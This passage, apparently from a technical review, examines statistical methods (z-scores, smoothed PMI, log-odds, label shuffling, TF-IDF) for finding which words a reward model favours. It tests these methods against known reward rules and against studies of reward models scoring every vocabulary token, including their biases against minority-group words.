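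$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed share of the word's occurrences that have the label, $p_0$ is the share expected by chance (one third), and $n$ is the number of occurrences. The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation, which shrinks as $n$ grows. With presence counts for $n$, "sorry" scores 9.5 with the low bin, "step" scores 6.1 with the high bin, and "mitochondria" scores 2.4.

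Even a z-score of 2.4 overstates the evidence linking "mitochondria" to the bin, because a bell curve is a poor approximation of chance variation in three responses. A value this high would occur by chance about 0.7% of the time under a bell curve, but the true probability is 3.7%.

Testing thousands of words at the usual significance thresholds will also produce many false positives. Gardner and colleagues use a Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. They divide 0.01 by SNLI's 28,000 distinct words, which requires a z-score of about 5. "Step" and "sorry" would pass that threshold, but "mitochondria" would not.

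Their test found many more words linked to labels in SNLI than a PMI ranking would suggest. The words with the highest z-scores were "for" and "to" for the neutral label and "there" for entailment. These words would not stand out in a PMI list because they are common and only slightly associated with one label.

Gardner and colleagues then checked whether trained models respond to such words. Among words that occur at least 20 times, they took the 50 with the highest z-scores and the 50 with the lowest for each label. They gave each word to a model trained on SNLI, once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the hypothesis with an empty premise, and averaged the probability the model gave the label. For entailment, the average was 14.7 percentage points higher for the high-scoring words than for the low-scoring ones. The difference was 12.5 points for contradiction and 7.9 for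 neutral. A model trained on RTE, an inference dataset about a hundredth the size of SNLI, showed a difference of 2.2 points for entailment.

This test is better evidence than a word list because it measures the model's response, but it has two limits here. First, Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not reflect how the model treats the words in a sentence. Second, the model had trained on the data that produced the list, whereas the responses in reward bins are usually new to the reward model. A word can therefore stand out in the bins without having been linked to preference in training.

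Gardner and colleagues argue that in tasks that require understanding language, no single word should carry information about the label, so every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. A review that contains "amazing" is more likely to be positive, but a competent reader knows that the word can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence. This premise seems too strict for reward models. A developer may want a model to penalize certain slurs in nearly every context, so a significant correlation is not in itself a fault.

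Their account of how the correlations arise is more useful here. Suppose there are two labels, and a dataset builder discards a fraction $r$ of the examples in which a certain word appears with the "wrong" label. The other label then accounts for $1/(2-r)$ of the word's remaining examples, which is 53% for $r=0.1$. Collecting more data in the same way leaves the share at 53% and only makes the deviation more statistically significant. Similarly, scoring more responses from a biased collection won't remove the bias.

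Ranking by significance has the opposite weakness to ranking by PMI. In a very large sample, a word found in 300,000 responses, 34% of them in the high bin, has a z-score of 7.7 and a PMI of 0.03 bits. It would outrank "step" even though it is almost perfectly balanced. One sensible compromise is to keep the words whose z-score passes the corrected threshold and then sort them by PMI.

### Log-odds with a prior

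Monroe and colleagues also divide a difference by its uncertainty, but they compare two groups directly. For the high and low bins, their measure starts from

$$\delta_w=\ln\frac{y_h+\alpha}{n_h+\alpha_0-y_h-\alpha}-\ln\frac{y_l+\alpha}{n_l+\alpha_0-y_l-\alpha}$$

The counts $y_h$ and $y_l$ are the uses of the word in the two bins, and $n_h$ and $n_l$ are the total numbers of words. The constant $\alpha$ is the prior. It works like smoothing, as if the analyst had already seen the word a few times in each bin, and $\alpha_0$ is its sum over the whole vocabulary. The variance of $\delta_w$ is approximately

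$$\frac{1}{y_h+\alpha}+\frac{1}{y_l+\alpha}$$

and dividing $\delta_w$ by the square root of this gives a z-score.

If every response in the example has 100 words and $\alpha$ is 0.01, the log-odds ratios of "mitochondria" and "step" are 5.71 and 0.92, respectively. Their standard deviations are 10.0 and 0.15, so their z-scores are 0.6 and 6.0. "Sorry" has a z-score of −7.6, which puts it at the low end. The exact z-score for "mitochondria" means little because the variance formula assumes counts much larger than the prior, and this word has a count of zero in the low bin, but ranking it below "step" is still correct.

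In the Senate speeches on abortion, Republicans had 5.4 times the Democrats' odds of using a form of "baby", which is informative, and 7.4 times the odds of using "April", which isn't. Adding 0.5 to the counts still left obscure words on top, including "Chinese" and "bankruptcy". "Bankruptcy" did have a connection to the debate, because a Democratic senator had proposed an amendment to stop people who protested at abortion clinics from avoiding fines through bankruptcy, but it is a poor summary of how the parties differed. After the division by the standard deviation, the Republican words were about the baby and the medical procedure, and the Democratic words were about women and their right to choose, though a few grammatical words, such as "the" and "not", still ranked too high.

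To push those down, Monroe and colleagues propose an informative prior, which sets each word's $\alpha$ in proportion to its frequency in background text, so a common word needs a bigger difference to stand out. *Artificial Impressions* (2025) used this version to compare the words in language models' responses, with 10,000 user prompts from a chat dataset as the background. That background would only slightly shrink the score of a phrase that is common in models' responses but rare in users' prompts, so a separate collection of model responses seems a better choice for reward bins.

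*Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) computes the z-scores separately on two benchmarks and ranks each word by the lower of its two scores, so a word that stands out only because of the tasks in one benchmark ranks lower. An analyst could do the same with two unrelated sets of prompts.

### Shuffled labels

The formulas above assume that a word's occurrences are independent, which is rarely true of responses. Several answers to one question share much of their vocabulary, and "I'm" and "sorry" often appear together. Shuffling the bin labels avoids part of the problem. The analyst leaves every response intact, reassigns the 900 labels at random, recomputes the word list, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. "Step" would appear in the high bin about 100 times per shuffle on average, and usually between 87 and 113 times, compared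 with its real count of 150.

The shuffles also account for the number of words tested. If the analyst records the highest smoothed PMI in each shuffled list, a word whose smoothed PMI in the real list exceeds nearly all of these maxima is unlikely to rank high by chance. The comparison is useless with unsmoothed PMI, because some word that occurs once will always reach 1.58.

Montemurro and Zanette (2009), in *Towards the quantification of the semantic information encoded in written language*, used a related baseline for books. They divided a book into equal parts, measured how much information each word gave about which part it came from, and subtracted the average result for the same book with its words in random order. In Darwin's *The Origin of Species*, "instinct" occurs 69 times, almost all in two stretches of the book, while the 1,123 uses of "for" are spread roughly evenly. The subtraction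 matters most for rare words, because a word with three uses can appear in at most three parts and so looks concentrated even in random text.

Montemurro and Zanette shuffle the words. With reward bins, it is better to shuffle only the responses' bin labels, because shuffling the words would break up the responses and treat each word as an independent draw.

The result also depends on whether labels are shuffled across the whole sample or only among responses to the same prompt. If the bins pool responses to all prompts, and one prompt has only high-scoring responses, the words on its topic will stand out against a shuffle of the whole sample. Shuffling within each prompt leaves this prompt's labels unchanged, so its topic words score the same in every shuffle as they did with the real labels, and they no longer count as a finding. For within-prompt bins, only the within-prompt shuffle matches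 how the analyst made the bins.

### Words that stand out in the medium bin

A high PMI with the high or low bin suggests whether a word raises or lowers the score, but a high PMI with the medium bin does not, and such a word may have no consistent effect on the score.

Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and are split into three bins with equal numbers of responses. The boundaries between the bins then lie 0.43 standard deviations above and below the mean. If a fairly rare word adds one standard deviation to the score of any response that contains it, 72% of those responses land in the high bin and 21% in the medium bin. If the word subtracts the same amount, 72% land in the low bin and 21% in the medium bin. A shift in either direction therefore moves responses out of the medium bin.

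Words rank high for the medium bin when the scores of responses containing them cluster near the average. If those scores have the same mean as all scores but half the standard deviation, 61% of the responses fall in the medium bin, for a PMI of 0.87 bits. This could happen because the word belongs to a stock phrase in near-identical responses, or because it accompanies one property that raises the score and another that lowers it. The word could also raise the score of responses that would otherwise have been poor. If "however" occurred in 20 high, 60 medium and 20 low responses, its counts would fit all these explanations.

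The reverse pattern is just as ambiguous. A word that appears in 45 high, 10 medium and 45 low responses has a PMI of 0.43 with both the high and low bins, so it would appear in both lists. The reward model might reward it in some contexts and penalize it in others.

The medium bin is more useful as a check on the high and low bins. The PMI of "step" falls from 0.58 in the high bin to −0.15 in the medium bin and −0.74 in the low bin, as expected for a word associated with higher scores throughout the range. If a word stands out in the high bin but is rarer in the medium bin than in the low bin, its link to the score is more complicated than the high-bin list suggests.

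### Mutual information with a learned reward

Averaging PMI over every combination of outcomes, each weighted by its probability, gives ordinary mutual information:

$$I(W;B)=\sum_{w,b}P(w,b)\,\log_2\frac{P(w,b)}{P(w)\,P(b)}$$

For a single word, $W$ has two values, present and absent. In the example, the mutual information is 0.100 bits for "sorry", 0.051 for "step" and 0.005 for "mitochondria". Weighting by probability keeps the rare word "mitochondria" low in the ranking without any smoothing. However, the score has no direction, so it ranks "sorry" first without showing that the word belongs to the low bin.

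Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2022) applied mutual information to rewards in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning Models via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but for properties of words rather than the words themselves. They used reinforcement learning to train an expert model to summarize news articles, with a reward based on overlap with a human summary. They then trained a discriminator network to distinguish the expert's word choices from those of a novice model, and treated its output as the reward for each word. The discriminator is therefore an estimate of what the expert was doing, not a reward model trained on human preferences.

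The rewards had a normalized mutual information of 0.42 with the number of times a word appeared in the expert's summaries, 0.24 with the word's length in letters, and 0.20 with its part of speech. Xie and colleagues concluded that a word's length influences the model's decisions more than its part of speech does.

The figures don't support this. Mutual information measures association, so the influence could come from anything correlated with word length. Estimates of it also tend to be too high in finite samples, especially for properties with many possible values. There were 36 parts of speech, while a count of appearances can take far more values and may nearly identify the word. A baseline with shuffled rewards would show how much of the 0.42 comes from this bias, but Xie and colleagues don't report one. They also rescaled the rewards to add up to 1 within each summary, so a word in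 a short summary tends to get a larger reward than the same word in a long one.

The rewards themselves are also in doubt. The novice that learned from them scored 14.21 on a standard measure of overlap with human summaries, while the expert scored 42.80. A reward that captured most of what the expert was doing should have produced a better imitation, although Xie and colleagues attribute the gap to the general limits of this kind of training.

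### Using both rankings

No known published study applies both TF-IDF and PMI to high, medium and low reward bins. The closest work is by Nahum and colleagues, who used only TF-IDF to list words for five levels of self-reported motivation. They chose it partly because it doesn't depend on another language model, whose biases could affect the results. PMI has the same advantage, and computing both takes little more computation than computing one because they start from the same counts.

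TF-IDF and PMI are also related mathematically. If each response is a document and we record only whether a word is present, a word that occurs in $\mathrm{df}$ of $N$ responses has a PMI of $\log(N/\mathrm{df})$ with each response that contains it, which is the classic IDF. TF-IDF therefore already contains a kind of PMI, computed with a single response instead of a bin. *The hypergeometric test performs comparably to TF-IDF on standard text analysis tasks* (2020) traces the link between TF-IDF and mutual information to Aizawa (2003) and notes that Robertson (2004) found it hard to accept as an explanation of why IDF works.

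On the example counts, TF-IDF with each response as a document ranks the high bin's words in the order "step", "the", "sorry", "mitochondria". PMI without smoothing ranks them "mitochondria", "step", "the", "sorry". With smoothing, PMI also puts "step" first. Both rankings use the same 150 responses, so their agreement isn't independent evidence for "step", and only a new set of responses could confirm the result.

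## Tests on reward functions whose favoured words are known

An analyst can't tell whether a plausible list, such as one that puts "step" first, is correct without knowing what the scorer rewards. If the scorer is a hand-written rule, the analyst can check the list against that rule.

Judging a word ranking by its plausibility is a poor substitute for testing it where the favoured words are known. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, used four common methods to score how much each word in one sentence from a film review had influenced a classifier's result. The name "eastwood" got the highest score under one method, the lowest under two and a middling score under the fourth.

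Bastings and colleagues created a known right answer by inserting made-up tokens into real reviews and comments and letting those tokens decide the label. They then added these texts to the original training data. Classifiers trained on the mixture were at least 99.7% accurate on new texts in which the planted tokens set the label. Classifiers trained only on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, so nothing else in the texts revealed the label. An analyst could do the same with a real reward model by adding preference pairs to its training data in which the chosen response always contains a rare word.

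They evaluated each ranking with two measures. Precision at $k$ is the share of the top $k$ words that belong to the rule, where $k$ is the number of words in the rule. Mean rank is the average position of the rule's words in the ranking. Suppose a rule that rewards only the word "step" had scored the 900 example responses. PMI without smoothing ranks "mitochondria" first in the high bin and "step" second, so its precision at 1 is 0 and its mean rank is 2. With smoothing, "step" ranks first, so both measures are 1.

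A list of single words couldn't reveal some of the planted rules. In one, the order of two tokens determines the label when both are present, and either token alone has no effect. If the two labels are equally common, each token appears about equally often under both, so its PMI is close to zero. Ranking pairs of adjacent words wouldn't help much either, because the two tokens could be up to 50 tokens apart.

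*Pando* (2026) scores explanations by how well they help someone predict a model's decisions. It trains language models to follow decision trees over ten named fields, gives an agent ten inputs with the model's decisions, and asks the agent to predict decisions on new inputs, with or without the output of an interpretability tool. Researchers could test a word list the same way. If people who see ten scored responses and the list predict new scores no better than people who see only the responses, the list has given them no useful information.

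*IR$^3$* (2026) treats five existing reward models as ground truth and compares a reconstructed reward with each. This works for checking scores but not word rankings, because the reward models are neural networks and no one has a correct list of the words they favour.

None of these studies, or the ones that follow, built word lists from reward bins, but readers can work out what such a list would contain from the studies' rules, counts and edited texts.

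### A reward for pleasant adjectives

The simplest case comes from Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*. They wrote 250 prompts of the form "The … is", completed each one with a toxic adjective and with a non-toxic one, and trained a small language model (Pythia, with 70 million parameters) on the 500 sentences. They then trained it further by reinforcement learning with this reward:

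| Adjectives in the output | Reward before noise |
|---|---|
| Non-toxic only | +0.5 |
| Toxic only | −0.5 |
| Both | −0.3 |
| Neither | 0 |

Except where the output had no listed adjective, the rule added random noise between −0.2 and 0.2. Joselowitz and colleagues counted the adjectives in 500 outputs before and after the reinforcement learning:

| | Toxic | Non-toxic | On neither list |
|---|---|---|---|
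| Before | 151 (28 distinct) | 217 (50 distinct) | 132 (98 distinct) |
| After | 0 | 499 (31 distinct) | 1 |

The words on neither list were mostly inventions of the model.

An analyst who scored the earlier outputs and split them into thirds would get a good word list. If each output has one adjective, the high bin holds 167 non-toxic outputs. The medium bin holds the other 50 non-toxic outputs and 117 that score exactly 0, and the low bin holds the other 15 that score 0 and all 151 toxic outputs. Every toxic adjective occurs only in the low bin, so it has the highest possible PMI with that bin. Some of the invented words do too, because the analyst had to split the outputs tied at 0 between two bins. Smoothing would move most of these invented words down the list, since they usually occur once, while a toxic adjective occurs about five times on average.

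The outputs from after training give a useless word list, because all but one score between 0.3 and 0.7, and the differences within that range are only noise. The low bin would hold words such as "pleasant" and "productive" that scored low by chance. Shuffling the bin labels would correctly show that no adjective stands out, but the analyst might then conclude that the scorer ignores adjectives, even though it responds only to adjectives.

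### Words missing from the sample

Bins built from those later outputs can't show which words the rule penalizes, because the model has stopped using them. This is a serious problem for anyone studying a reward model through the outputs of the language model it trained, because more effective training leaves less of the penalized content in those outputs.

The model also stopped using at least 19 rewarded words. The number of distinct non-toxic adjectives fell from 50 to 31, even though the rule rewarded them all equally. A word's absence from the high bin's list therefore doesn't mean that the word has no effect on the score.

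Sampling more outputs from the same model would help only slowly. If a word occurs in a share $p$ of responses, the chance that a sample of $n$ responses misses it is $(1-p)^n$. For a word that occurs in one response in a thousand, a sample of 500 misses it 61% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 3,000 responses. One appearance is far too few to rank the word. Sampling more randomly may not be enough either. Joselowitz and colleagues used a temperature of 1.4, which makes unlikely words more likely, and still got no toxic adjectives in 500 outputs.

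It is better to also score text from another source, the obvious one being the language model before reinforcement learning. Joselowitz and colleagues used that model's outputs when reconstructing the reward from behavior. They took non-toxic outputs of the trained model as good examples and toxic outputs of the earlier model as bad ones, then fitted a scorer that gives the good examples higher scores.

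The reconstructed scorer had a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.90 and a Kendall's tau of 0.40. With 250 sentences of each kind, the precision and recall fit 225 correct answers in one class and 77 errors in the other, or about 80% correct overall. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The value of 0.40 is better than it looks if the comparison was with the noisy rewards. About half of all pairs consist of two toxic or two non-toxic sentences, whose order in those rewards is random, so even a scorer that separated the classes perfectly would get only about 0.50.

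They also varied the mix of toxic and non-toxic examples. Precision was 0.64 with no toxic examples and rose to 0.74 as they added some. Adding more non-toxic examples to a fixed set of toxic ones worsened both precision and tau. They suggest that a few informative negative examples may be more useful than many similar positive ones, which is also good advice for choosing responses to put in bins.

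The ranking method should be tested on the original rule, which is available and takes almost no compute to run. A word list made with the reconstructed scorer would be a poor test, because errors in the list could come from the ranking or from the 20% of sentences that the scorer gets wrong.

### Deleting a word and scoring again

In a larger experiment, Joselowitz and colleagues used a toxicity classifier as the original scorer and comments from Wikipedia discussions as text. They reconstructed the reward with two models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, and then edited some comments to see how the scores changed. Higher scores mean less toxic text. The edits work as word removal tests, though some only roughly.

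| Edit | Original scorer | 410M model | 70M model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting an insult from the end of a short complaint | 1.28 → 4.13 | −8.74 → −2.27 | 1.37 → 1.39 |
| Rewording a polite comment about page deletion | 5.21 → 5.28 | 18.28 → 7.75 | 14.29 → 6.62 |
| Rewording a polite comment about violation reports | 5.23 → 5.28 | 3.44 → 3.93 | 7.21 → 7.58 |
| Rewriting a polite comment about history with swearing | 5.19 → −1.92 | 16.02 → −9.58 | 15.87 → 1.77 |

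The first edit is the cleanest because it removes two words and leaves a complete sentence. It changes the original scorer's output substantially. The 410M model's score moves in the same direction, by about a quarter of the gap between its average scores for toxic and non-toxic comments. The 70M model's score hardly changes, which fits its results on the test comments, where it recognized only half of the toxic ones while the 410M model recognized 95.2%. A reconstructed reward therefore may not penalize an insult that the original penalized.

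The 70M model does respond to some toxic language. When Joselowitz and colleagues removed a longer vulgar phrase from another comment, the comment's score rose from −1.34 to 2.70. They conclude that removing toxic words raises the scores of both models, but the evidence for the 70M model is weak because it comes from two deletions, one of which barely changed the score. They also write that adding toxic words leads to negative rewards, but the 70M model's scores stayed positive in both of their examples, despite falling a long way.

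In the second row, rewording a polite comment without altering its meaning lowered the 410M model's score by 10.53, while deleting the insult raised it by only 6.47. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the rewording changed most of a long paragraph, and the rewording in the third row had little effect. Still, the change of 6.47 is hard to interpret without knowing how much the score moves after a harmless edit of similar size. A good control would be to delete two neutral words from the same place in a similar comment. The problem doesn't arise for the original scorer, because both rewordings moved its score by less than 0.1.

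The last row hardly tests individual words. The rewrite added swearing but also turned a calm remark into a rant, so a scorer could respond to the tone without giving weight to any particular word.

Even a perfect removal test can give a misleading answer, as the adjective rule demonstrates. Deleting a toxic adjective changes the reward, on average, by

- +0.5 if the text has no other listed adjective
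- +0.8 if it also has a non-toxic one
- 0 if it also has another toxic one.

An analyst who tested only texts with two insults would conclude that neither insult matters. The analyst can avoid this mistake by testing a word in many responses and looking at the spread of the changes in reward as well as their average.

### A table of word values

Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, used a reward that is itself a list of words. It comes from the VADER lexicon, in which ten people rated each word from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). If $V(t)$ is the average rating of token $t$, the reward for a text $s$ is

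$$\mathrm{Reward}(s)=\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{1}{5}\sum_{t\in s}V(t),\,-10,\,+10\right)$$

where "clip" cuts off anything outside the range from −10 to 10. Without these limits, the training tended to collapse. Marks and colleagues gave a language model the openings of film reviews and trained it to continue them in ways that raised this reward.

This rule tests a word ranking more strictly than the adjective rule does, because it gives each word its own value. An analyst can check whether the ranking puts words in the right order, as well as whether it finds them. The correct result of every removal test is also known. Deleting a word rated +3 lowers the reward by 0.6, unless the text's sum is above the limit of 10. For example, eighteen such words sum to 10.8, so deleting one leaves the reward at 10.

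False positives are just as easy to identify. If "soundtrack" has no rating but occurs mostly in enthusiastic reviews, it would rank high for the high bin, even though the table shows that it has no effect on the reward. The rule also ignores negation, so "not good" gets the same reward as "good". A list of single words with "good" near the top would therefore describe this scorer accurately, but it might be misleading for a scorer that takes whole sentences into account.

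The reward adds up the words in the opening of the review as well as in the continuation, so a harsh opening lowers the score of every continuation. Real reward models share this problem. Pooling all the continuations would put some in the low bin because of words the model didn't generate. Within-prompt binning prevents this as long as no text reaches the limits.

Marks and colleagues instead asked whether the trained model had learned the values in the table. They took review text containing a rated word and replaced that word with a positive, a neutral and a negative one, as in "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". They measured how far apart the model's internal states were for these versions and trained a simple predictor on the distances. They could then compare the predictor's estimate for a word with the table. They give the hypothetical example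 of "precious", which people rate as positive but a trained model might treat as negative.

A word list drawn from the trained model's outputs depends on both the values in the reward table and what the model learned. If "precious" were missing from the high bin, the table might give it a low value, or the model might never have learned its high value. Scoring existing text directly with the table avoids this ambiguity.

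### Planted keywords

Bou and colleagues also used irrelevant keywords to test their reconstructed reward for non-toxic text. They inserted the keywords into some prompts and compared three ways of telling the marked cases from the clean ones. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen marked case gets a higher value than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

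| Signal | AUC |
|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier's score for the output | about 0.55–0.58 |
| Average reconstructed reward | about 0.63–0.70 |
| Uncertainty of the reconstructed reward | about 0.86–0.88 |

The method produces a range of rewards that fit the evidence, and its uncertainty about a text is how much those rewards disagree. This uncertainty was clearly the best at finding the markers. But it also had a correlation of 0.989 with how far a text lay from the training data, so it may simply detect unusual text, whether or not the reward favours the words in it. Bou and colleagues expect a reward that has learned to rely on a keyword to be overconfident about it, in which case high uncertainty would be a sign that the keyword is *not* a learned shortcut.

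The middle row is the most relevant to word lists. An AUC of 0.63 to 0.70 means the markers are associated with a moderate shift in the reward. If the markers are in the text whose words the analyst counts, a fifth of the texts have them, and the scores follow bell curves of equal width, then 48% to 56% of the marked texts would fall in the same outer bin. This would give the marker a PMI of about 0.5 to 0.75 bits, roughly the same as "step" in the example of 900 responses, so an ordinary list would probably include it.

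If the analyst chooses at random which responses get the planted words, the responses with and without them differ only by chance in topic, length and tone. A planted word's rank in the list then reflects its effect on the score. The ranks of other words may also reflect the topic, length or tone of the responses that contain them.

### One rule a list should recover and one it should miss

Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) wrote 20 simple reward functions for *PoEM*, a study of whether existing models can predict the result of training on a new reward. Each function computes its score directly from the text. The study didn't use these functions to test word rankings, so the discussion of two of them below is reasoning rather than a reported result.

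One rule scores a response by the share of its words that are second-person pronouns, and a word list should recover it. Suppose half of the 900 responses contain "you" and none contain any other second-person pronoun. The 450 responses without "you" all score zero, so every response in the high bin contains "you" and none in the low bin do. The PMI of "you" with the high bin is then 1 bit, based on 300 responses, and few words could match that by chance.

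The analyst could still miss the favoured words by removing stopwords such as "you" and "your". Counting only whether each response contains a word can also hide a favoured pronoun if it is too common. If 90% of the responses contain "you", its PMI with the high bin can't exceed 0.15 bits, even when every response in that bin has it. In that case, the bins differ in how often the word occurs relative to the length of the response, so the analyst should compare its share of all the words in each bin.

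The other rule counts the paragraphs that have at least ten words. No word list can recover it, because splitting a response into words removes the line breaks. The same 200 words score 1 as a single paragraph and 5 as five paragraphs of 40 words each, but each word's count is the same in both cases.

The ranking would still list words, which makes the failure harder to notice. Responses with many paragraphs tend to be long, so they contain a wider range of words, and they may use "first", "however" and "finally" to connect the parts. These words would rank high, and a reader could easily conclude that the scorer rewards well-organized arguments. Removal tests would reveal the mistake. Deleting "finally" leaves the score unchanged unless its paragraph has exactly ten words, in which case deleting any other word in that paragraph would lower the score just as much. Joining two of the five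 paragraphs lowers the score by 1 without changing any words.

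## Scoring every word in the vocabulary directly

To check a word ranking for a real reward model, an analyst can build a rough table of word values by giving the model each word in the vocabulary as a complete answer to a fixed question and recording the score. This doesn't require a sample of responses, so the table also includes words that no sampled response contains.

Christian and colleagues did this with ten reward models that anyone can download. Nine were in the top twenty on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models, and the tenth was the highest-ranked model with two billion parameters. The largest had 27 billion parameters. Each started as a language model from Google's Gemma 2 family or Meta's Llama 3 family.

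Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" That meant about 256,000 answers for a Gemma model and 128,000 for a Llama model. Besides English words, the vocabularies contain word fragments, words in other languages, emoji and pieces of computer code. This method is impractical for longer answers, because a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens gives about 66 billion two-token answers.

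### The best and worst answers

The table gives examples from the two ends of four models' rankings.

| Reward model | Among the highest | Among the lowest |
|---|---|---|
| GRM Gemma 2B | "LOVE", "felicity", "sonder", "wonder" | "Hitler", "murderers", "ransomware", slurs |
| GRM Llama 3B | "freedom", "LOVE", "LIFE", "CONNECTION" | ".assertFalse", "homosexuals", "jihadists" |
| Skywork Llama 8B | "LIFE", "LOVE", "disputed", "opinion" | "racism", "Syria", "Venezuela", "cigarettes" |
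| ArmoRM Llama 8B | "LOVE", "Happiness", "LIFE", "Harmony" | "terrorism", "Democrats", "Republicans" |

The writer John Koenig coined "sonder" in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. Few people would think of the word, and a sample of ordinary responses would almost never contain it.

The lists differ more at the bottom than at the top, even for the two GRM models, which come from the same developer. The lowest tokens for the Gemma version are mostly words for violence, along with insults, while those for the Llama version are mostly code fragments. Christian and colleagues attribute the first pattern to training for harmlessness and the second to training for helpfulness. They may be right, but a code fragment could also score low because it doesn't answer the question, and neither explanation fits "Venezuela". The score alone doesn't show whether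 a token is at the bottom because it names something terrible, because it isn't an answer, or because it often appeared in responses that raters rejected.

The scores also spread out more at the top. In all ten models, most tokens scored low and a few scored far above the rest, though in one model the asymmetry was slight. Christian and colleagues matched the tokens to word lists that rate sentiment and found that, on average, scores rose more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones. This held in eight of the ten models. They note that the pattern may suit a reward model's purpose, since reinforcement learning pushes a language model toward the top of the scale and needs fine distinctions there.

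If the scores of full responses have the same distribution, the low and medium reward bins would cover narrow ranges. Many responses would then fall in one rather than the other because of tiny differences in score, and the low bin's word list would be noisier than the high bin's. A histogram of the scores would show whether this is a problem.

### Reversing the question

Christian and colleagues also asked for "the best thing ever", which gave nearly the same results, and "the worst thing ever". Negative words scored higher for "worst", as they should, but the ranking did not fully reverse. Many tokens scored low for both "best" and "worst", and a few scored high for both, including "sonder", "depends" and "impossible". On average, the scores for "worst" also rose more steeply among negative words than among positive ones, but only five of the ten models had this pattern.

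The reversal is a useful control. If a word scores low for "greatest" because of its meaning, it should score higher when the question is about the worst thing. If its score stays low, the model is probably responding to something else, such as whether the token is a word.

Christian and colleagues suggest that asking raters to pick the better response, as is usual, may leave reward models less sensitive to differences among bad responses. Asking for the worse response instead could produce different data, because people don't always choose consistently. In an experiment they cite, participants considered two holidays, one with strong attractions and strong drawbacks and the other with few of either. Participants tended to pick the first both when asked which they preferred and when asked which they would cancel. Christian and colleagues did not train a reward model on the reversed instruction,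 so its effect on scores is still a guess.

### Words for groups of people

The most troubling low scores went to words for groups of people. In GRM Llama 3B, "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score in the vocabulary, lower than "jihadists". In GRM Gemma 2B, "blacks" was among the lowest-scoring tokens.

Christian and colleagues compared the reward models' rankings with human rankings from EloEverything, a website where volunteers choose between pairs of topics taken from Wikipedia. About 12,500 users had made 1.8 million choices among more than 7,000 topics. The models scored the same topics as answers to a reworded question about the greatest thing, person or concept. Kendall's tau averaged 0.29 between the human ranking and a model's, compared with 0.55 between pairs of models. People ranked "Black people" around 203rd, but its average rank across the models was 6,591st. "Sex" dropped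 from around 70th in the human ranking to around 2,000th in the models' rankings, and "Universe" dropped from first to 320th.

The volunteers aren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures and answered a different question ("Which do you rank higher?"). But a gap of more than 6,000 places is hard to attribute to those differences alone.

Christian and colleagues also ran a separate search on GRM Gemma 2B, using an adapted algorithm that swaps tokens in a short answer to raise or lower its score. The lowest-scoring two-token answers it found combined a code fragment with "Jews", whether the question asked for the "greatest" or the "worst". This is some evidence that the low score doesn't depend on which question was asked. They think that words for minorities appear too often in unsafe responses that raters rejected, and that the models learned to penalize the words themselves. They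 couldn't check this, because developers document their training data poorly.

Their account is plausible, but the rankings lack a comparison with neutral words for people. "Pathologist" had exactly the same score as "blacks" in GRM Gemma 2B, and a word for a kind of person may be a poor answer to this question whoever it refers to. Scoring "teachers", "Norwegians" and many similar plurals would show how much of the penalty is specific to minorities. In a ranking from reward bins, the same words could instead look bad because they occur mostly in responses about discrimination or violence.

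### Common words and higher scores

Christian and colleagues also tested whether common words score higher than rare ones. They related each word's score to the logarithm of its frequency in the British National Corpus. Since positive words tend to be more common in English, they repeated the analysis with sentiment held constant. The table shows how many of the ten models gave significantly higher scores to more common words.

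| Question | Frequency alone | Sentiment held constant |
|---|---|---|
| "best thing ever" | 10 | 2 |
| "greatest thing ever" | 8 | 5 |
| "worst thing ever" | 7 | 8 |

They conclude that the effect survives the control and compare it to the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like things more after meeting them often. This fits the last row, but in the first row the effect disappears in eight of the ten models. Sentiment can explain the difference. Positive words are more frequent and are good answers to "best", which makes frequency look more important than it is. For "worst", where positive words are bad answers, their greater frequency hides part of the frequency effect until sentiment is held constant.

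The table also counts significant results without giving effect sizes, which could be very small. If the second analysis left out words without a sentiment rating, it had less data, which could account for some of the drop from 10 to 2. The tendency also has exceptions, such as the rare words "felicity" and "sonder", which are near the top of one model's list. A cautious reading is that some reward models favor common words beyond what sentiment explains, and that the number of models that do depends heavily on the question.

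This matters for rankings from reward bins because those rankings also depend on word frequency. Common words already tend to rank high by TF-IDF in every bin. If the reward model also favors common words, they will be on the high bin's list for both reasons, and TF-IDF can't separate the two effects.

A word's frequency alone doesn't raise its PMI score, but a reward model's preference for common words still would. Suppose 500 rare words each occur in ten responses, and this preference puts 40% of those responses in the low bin instead of the expected 33%. A typical word then has four responses in the low bin, compared with 3.3 expected by chance. Its z-score is 0.45, too small to notice. Together, though, the words have 2,000 of their 5,000 occurrences in the low bin, for a z-score of 10 if the occurrences are independent. The low bin's list would contain more rare words than it should,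 and an analyst might look for a theme in words that have only their rarity in common.

A simple check is to group words by how many responses contain them and see whether each group's occurrences divide between the bins more unevenly than with shuffled labels. If rare words as a group lean toward the low bin, it makes sense to compare each word only with others of similar frequency. But this correction can also remove a real effect of word rarity on the scores. For example, raters may dislike jargon, and a reward model that has learned this will give lower scores to responses full of rare words.

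Word frequency may affect the scores of full responses less, because a 200-word response contains many common words whatever its subject, while a one-word answer can be a single rare word. Christian and colleagues didn't measure the effect in ordinary responses.

### The influence of the base model

Christian and colleagues suspect that the preference for common words comes from the base model, the language model that a developer trains further into a reward model. A language model learns to predict text, so it assigns high probabilities to common tokens, and some of this tendency may remain after training on preferences.

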